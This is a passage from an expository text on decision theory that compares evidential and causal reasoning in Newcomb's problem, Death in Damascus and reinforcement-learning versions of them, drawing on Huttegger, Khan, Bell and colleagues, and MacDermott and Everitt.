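Suppose 1,000 people play and half of them one-box. Of the 500 one-boxers, 495 find the million, so the observational value of one-boxing is $990,000. Of the 500 two-boxers, 5 find it, so the observational value of two-boxing is $11,000. Half of the opaque boxes are full, and because the predictor finishes before anyone chooses, forcing people's choices wouldn't change that. If everyone had to one-box, they would average $500,000, and if everyone had to two-box, $501,000. The evidential agent compares the observational values and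 one-boxes, while the causal agent compares the averages under forced choice and two-boxes.

The prizes are the same as in Newcomb's Soda, so conditioning again favours one-boxing if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues argue that similar situations are common, for example when employers predict whether their employees are trustworthy. They also cite a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

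### The policy as the common cause

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw the problem with an extra node for the agent's decision rule, which is its policy. In simplified form, the policy has one arrow to the act and another to the prediction. The prediction and the act both affect the payoff. The graph has one back-door path:

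act ← policy → prediction → payoff

An evidential agent one-boxes because its act is evidence about its policy, and its policy is evidence about what the predictor did. Conditioning on the policy blocks this path, just as conditioning on the craving did in the smoking example.

Suppose the predictor always detects people's policies correctly, but 1% of people slip and do the opposite of what they meant to.

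| Policy | Opaque box | Took one box | Took both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Full | 495 | 5 |
| Two-box | Empty | 5 | 495 |

People who know that their policy is to one-box can expect $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,001,000 from taking both. For people who know that their policy is to two-box, these values are $0 and $1,000. In both cases, the observational and interventional values agree, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

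The slips provide positivity, but the agent must also be extremely sure of its policy. Two-boxing has the higher observational value only if the chance of the million given one-boxing exceeds the chance given two-boxing by less than 0.001, because $1,000 is a thousandth of the million. In this example, an agent that believes it is a one-boxer has to be about 99.999% sure, because slips are so rare that taking both boxes would otherwise make it doubt its policy. The requirement was looser in the smoking example, where the gap in the chance of cancer only had to be below 0.1.

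### Evidentialists who one-box

Huttegger describes two ways evidentialists can respond. They can defend one-boxing, or they can try to bring causal considerations into their theory without changing its core. Eells and Jeffrey took the second approach and welcomed an argument that leads evidential agents to two-box. Khan names Ahmed, Terence Horgan and Paul Horwich among those who support one-boxing.

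Ahmed's position is compatible with his argument that self-knowledge removes the correlation in realistic medical cases. An agent can know its desires well enough that it learns nothing about a lesion from its act, and still believe that the predictor knows something about the agent that the agent doesn't. Its act then remains evidence about the prediction.

One-boxers also point out that they leave with $990,000 on average and two-boxers with $11,000, and ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so rational. Two-boxers can use the table to answer that the two groups did not face the same boxes. Among people whose opaque box was full, those who took both boxes got $1,000 more.

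### Reaching self-knowledge by deliberating

It is odd to assume that an agent knows its policy while it is still deciding, so in Huttegger's model the agent learns its policy by deliberating. The model builds on earlier work by Skyrms.

Let q be the agent's probability that it will two-box. In Skyrms's model, q rises while two-boxing has the higher observational value, falls while one-boxing does, and stays constant when the values are equal. Skyrms also assumed that the correlation between act and prediction fades as the agent becomes sure of its choice. The chances of the million given one-boxing and given two-boxing therefore differ greatly when q is near one half, and the difference shrinks to zero as q approaches 0 or 1.

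This doesn't reliably lead to two-boxing. Suppose the gap is 3.2 × q × (1 − q), where q is the agent's probability that it will two-box. When the agent is undecided, the gap is 0.8 and one-boxing looks much better, so q falls and the gap shrinks. At q ≈ 0.0003 the gap reaches 0.001, where the two acts are equally good. If q fell further, two-boxing would look better and q would rise again. The agent therefore stays almost certain that it will one-box, but with what Skyrms called "nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent that began more than 99.97% sure of two-boxing would end up certain of it.

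Eells replied that agents feel an urgency to act, which pushes them out of indecision. Huttegger objects that urgency is not part of an agent's preferences, so appealing to it amounts to a new decision theory. He changes the other assumption instead. In his model, the chance of the million given one-boxing and the chance given two-boxing move towards each other as the agent learns about its own inclinations, however sure it is of its choice. Once they are equal, they stay equal.

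Suppose the gap starts at 0.8 and halves with each round of thought. For nine rounds, one-boxing looks better and the agent increasingly leans towards it. After the tenth, the gap is about 0.0008, so two-boxing looks better and the agent starts leaning towards that instead. It ends up certain that it will two-box, whatever its initial leaning.

In Skyrms's model, deliberation stops when the two acts look equally good. Huttegger sees no reason for a rational agent to stop there. The act and the prediction are still correlated, so there may be more to learn, and if the correlation weakens any further, two-boxing looks better.

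### When deliberation falls short

The gap has to fall below 0.001 for this to work. Huttegger accepts that it may not fall that far if the agent believes the predictor understands the agent's decisions better than the agent does. Such an agent thinks that something other than its beliefs, desires and the decision rule it endorses influences its choice. In Huttegger's terms, it does not act with integrity, and its evidential reasoning may still lead it to one-box.

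Lewis thought this was a serious limitation. He agreed that if full rationality includes self-knowledge, the tickle defence shows that a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem, but he wanted a decision theory to guide partly rational agents too. Huttegger replies that his aim is to compare the best versions of the two theories, and that causal decision theory is demanding too, since an agent must weigh every relevant causal hypothesis. He adds that a causal agent without integrity is also in an uncomfortable position, because it two-boxes without believing that its own reasons fully explain why.

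The model changes the agent's choice more than the payoff it can expect. An agent that has become certain it will two-box may also conclude that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. Huttegger describes one version of the model with this result. Khan notes that the agent's beliefs about the million can depend on how it deliberates, but that it takes both boxes in every case.

### Death in Damascus

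Khan (2023) tests Huttegger's model on another puzzle with a reliable predictor. In Damascus, Tereza meets Death, who tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already written down where he will look for her, and he usually predicts her location correctly. Surviving is worth 10 to her, and fleeing reduces her payoff by 1.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
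|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

If Death is right 99% of the time, the observational value of staying is 0.1 and that of fleeing is −0.9. The evidential agent stays, since it expects to die either way and staying saves the fare. The causal agent can't settle, because when it leans towards staying, Death is probably in Damascus and fleeing looks better, and the reverse happens when it leans towards fleeing. Some causal theorists recommend leaving the choice to a chance device. According to Khan, the agent should flee with probability 0.474, but setting the two causal values equal gives 0.449.

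Let s be the chance that Death is in Aleppo given that Tereza stays, and f the chance given that she flees. Staying is worth 10s and fleeing is worth 9 − 10f, so the two are equal when

s + f = 0.9

In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding condition is that the chances s and f differ by 0.001. Any process that makes them converge must reduce their difference below this, whatever its details. But convergence does not determine their sum.

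Khan thinks it most plausible that the agent moves both chances by equal amounts until they meet at their average, because it has no reason to trust one more than the other. Their sum then never changes, so the agent's starting beliefs alone determine what it ends up certain it will do. If Tereza starts with s = 0.01 and f = 0.99, the sum is 1 and she ends up certain that she will stay. If she starts with s = 0.01 and f = 0.8, the sum is 0.81 and she ends up certain that she will flee.

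Other ways of specifying the tickle give other answers. Suppose that Tereza starts with 0.01 and 0.99 again, but keeps one number fixed and adjusts the other to match. If both end at 0.99, staying is worth 9.9 and fleeing −0.9. If both end at 0.01, staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing 8.9. To reach the causal theorists' mixture, the two processes would need to run at just the right relative speeds, without the equal adjustment that Khan finds plausible. Khan concludes that agreement between the theories looks forced in this case.

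### An environment that responds to the policy

Suppose a learning agent faces Newcomb's problem many times. It one-boxes with probability p, and each time the opaque box holds $1,000,000 with the same probability p. The predictor knows the agent's policy but not how its random draw will turn out.

At any fixed p, one-boxing pays 1,000,000p on average and two-boxing pays 1,000,000p + 1,000. Nothing confounds the choice, because separate random draws decide the act and the contents of the box. Seeing and doing therefore agree, and as long as p is neither 0 nor 1, the agent can learn both values from its own play. The average reward of the whole policy is

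p × 1,000,000p + (1 − p) × (1,000,000p + 1,000) = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

| p | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 900,000 | 901,000 | 900,100 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 500,500 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 101,000 | 100,900 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In every row, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing. But an agent that responds by two-boxing more often moves down the table, and each step of 0.1 in p costs it $99,900. The claim that an online learner's values are interventional still holds within each row, but it doesn't cover what happens when the learner moves to another row.

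In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study such settings for value-based agents, which estimate the value of each action and favour the one with the highest estimate. They prove that these agents can converge only to a policy that is ratifiable in much the same sense as Jeffrey's decisions, meaning that each action the policy chooses must be best for an agent that follows it.

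Suppose the agent in the example settled on one-boxing and explored occasionally. Its estimates would approach the true values for that policy, under which two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, so it would abandon one-boxing. Always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy here, and it is the worst policy in the table.

While an agent's policy is still changing, its records can favour one-boxing. Suppose it plays 1,000 times with p = 0.9, then 1,000 times with p = 0.1, and averages everything. One-boxing has earned $820,000 on average and two-boxing $181,000, because most of the one-boxing happened when the box was usually full. The agent had the same observations under both policies, which was enough to make pooling safe when the environment did not depend on the policy. Here it does, so the version of the policy is a confounder. Conditioning on the version restores the $1,000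 difference in favour of two-boxing, so a learner that corrects its records in the usual way reaches the same conclusion as the tickle defence.

Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some cases an agent normally can't converge to it, and so doesn't converge at all. This happens in a learning version of Death in Damascus where Death goes to Aleppo with the same probability as Tereza's policy does. The only ratifiable policy is to flee with probability 0.45. Suppose Tereza takes whichever act has the higher estimated value 95% of the time and the other act 5% of the time. While she mostly stays, staying is worth 0.5 and fleeing 8.5, so she switches. While she mostly flees, fleeing is worth −0.5 and staying 9.5, so she switches back. She averages 0.9 in the first phase and 0 in the second, compared with 4.5 for the ratifiable policy.

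Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, study similar environments, which can simulate the agent and react to what it would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well across many of them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the result of Bell and colleagues as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, instead of only learning action values in an environment assumed to be fixed.

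### Three values for a sequence of choices

Everitt and colleagues had already distinguished ways of valuing policies in their work on sequences of choices. After a history h, an agent following policy π can predict the next observation o in three ways:

- the action-evidential value uses P(o | h, a), which conditions on the next action
- the policy-evidential value uses P(o | h, π), which conditions on everything the agent would do from now on, including in situations that may never arise
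- the causal value uses P(o | h, do(a)), which intervenes on the next action

The two evidential values are the same for a single choice, but they differ when a later choice is evidence about something that matters now.

In one example, half of all agents have the parasite that makes people fond of cats. An agent can pay a fee of 4 for a doctor who removes it, and otherwise an infected agent loses 10. Agents who skip the doctor may later meet a kitten, and infected agents are more likely to pet it. Both evidential agents know that they would not pet it. The action-evidential agent doesn't count this as evidence against infection until it meets the kitten, so it values skipping the doctor at −4.3 and pays the fee. The policy-evidential agent counts its plan not to pet as evidence now, which lowers its probability of infection from 0.5 to about 0.35. It values skipping the doctor at −3.5, so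 it doesn't pay. If everyone had to follow that plan, half would still be infected and the average value would be −5.

In a version of Newcomb's problem, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, Everitt and colleagues calculate these values:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then one-box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
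| Look, then two-box | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, one-box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, two-box | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

No plan has a higher policy-evidential value than looking and then one-boxing, but the agent would not carry it out. Once it has seen the contents, its act gives no further evidence about them, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. Both evidential agents therefore choose not to look. Looking removes the correlation, as a tickle would, and an evidential agent that can foresee this has a reason to avoid the information.

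### Two ways to intervene on a policy

Everitt and colleagues prove that a fourth candidate, intervening on all of the agent's future actions, gives the same prediction of the next observation as intervening on the next action alone. But these interventions set only the actions, and the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds to whatever produces them.

MacDermott and colleagues intervene on the decision rule instead. In their graph, this changes the prediction as well as the act, so setting the rule to one-boxing fills the box 99% of the time. They compare the verdicts in three problems. In the second, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor has put the million in if they expect the agent to one-box on seeing it. In the third, two agents with identical programs each decide whether to cooperate. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both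 cooperate than if both defect. The agents in the last two rows choose a rule without first updating on what they see.

| The agent chooses by | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes visible | Identical programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the act | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Intervening on the act | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Conditioning on the rule | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
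| Intervening on the rule | One-box | One-box | Defect |

When both boxes are visible, conditioning on the action and intervening on it give the same values, and both favour two-boxing. But agents who two-box on seeing the million will rarely see it, and MacDermott and colleagues put such agents' expected winnings at about $11,000. An agent that could commit beforehand to one-boxing whenever it saw the million could expect about $990,000.

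A causal agent can see the value of such a commitment. Everitt and colleagues let the agent pay $300,000, before the prediction, for a contract that fines it $2,000 for two-boxing. The agent signs because the contract causes the predictor to expect one-boxing, and it leaves with $700,000 instead of the $501,000 it would otherwise expect. It would not sign after the prediction.

The last column of the table shows that even an intervention on the rule can mean different things. Physically changing one agent's rule leaves the other agent's rule unchanged, so defecting is better. Functional decision theory instead treats the rule as shared by both agents, and recommends cooperating. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say how an agent could learn the effects of such a shared intervention from observation or experiment.

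Even when the observational and interventional values of its actions agree, an agent still has to work out what its policy affects. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion affects people's policies, but adopting a policy of abstaining doesn't change who has the lesion. In Newcomb's problem, the policy affects whether the opaque box contains the money. An agent can't tell whether its policy has such an effect from experience with a single policy. A learner with p = 0.5 finds the opaque box full half of the time, whether the predictor reads its policy or somebody fills the box by tossing a coin. The action of two-boxing is worth $1,000 more in both cases, but two-boxing is the best policy only if the box is filled by a coin toss.

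The learner has to vary its policy to find out whether the predictor reads it. If the predictor does, the learner will average $900,100 with p = 0.9 and $100,900 with p = 0.1. If a coin flip decides whether the box is filled, the averages will be $500,100 and $500,900. A person who faces the boxes only once can't run this experiment and has to rely on what they know about how the predictor works.
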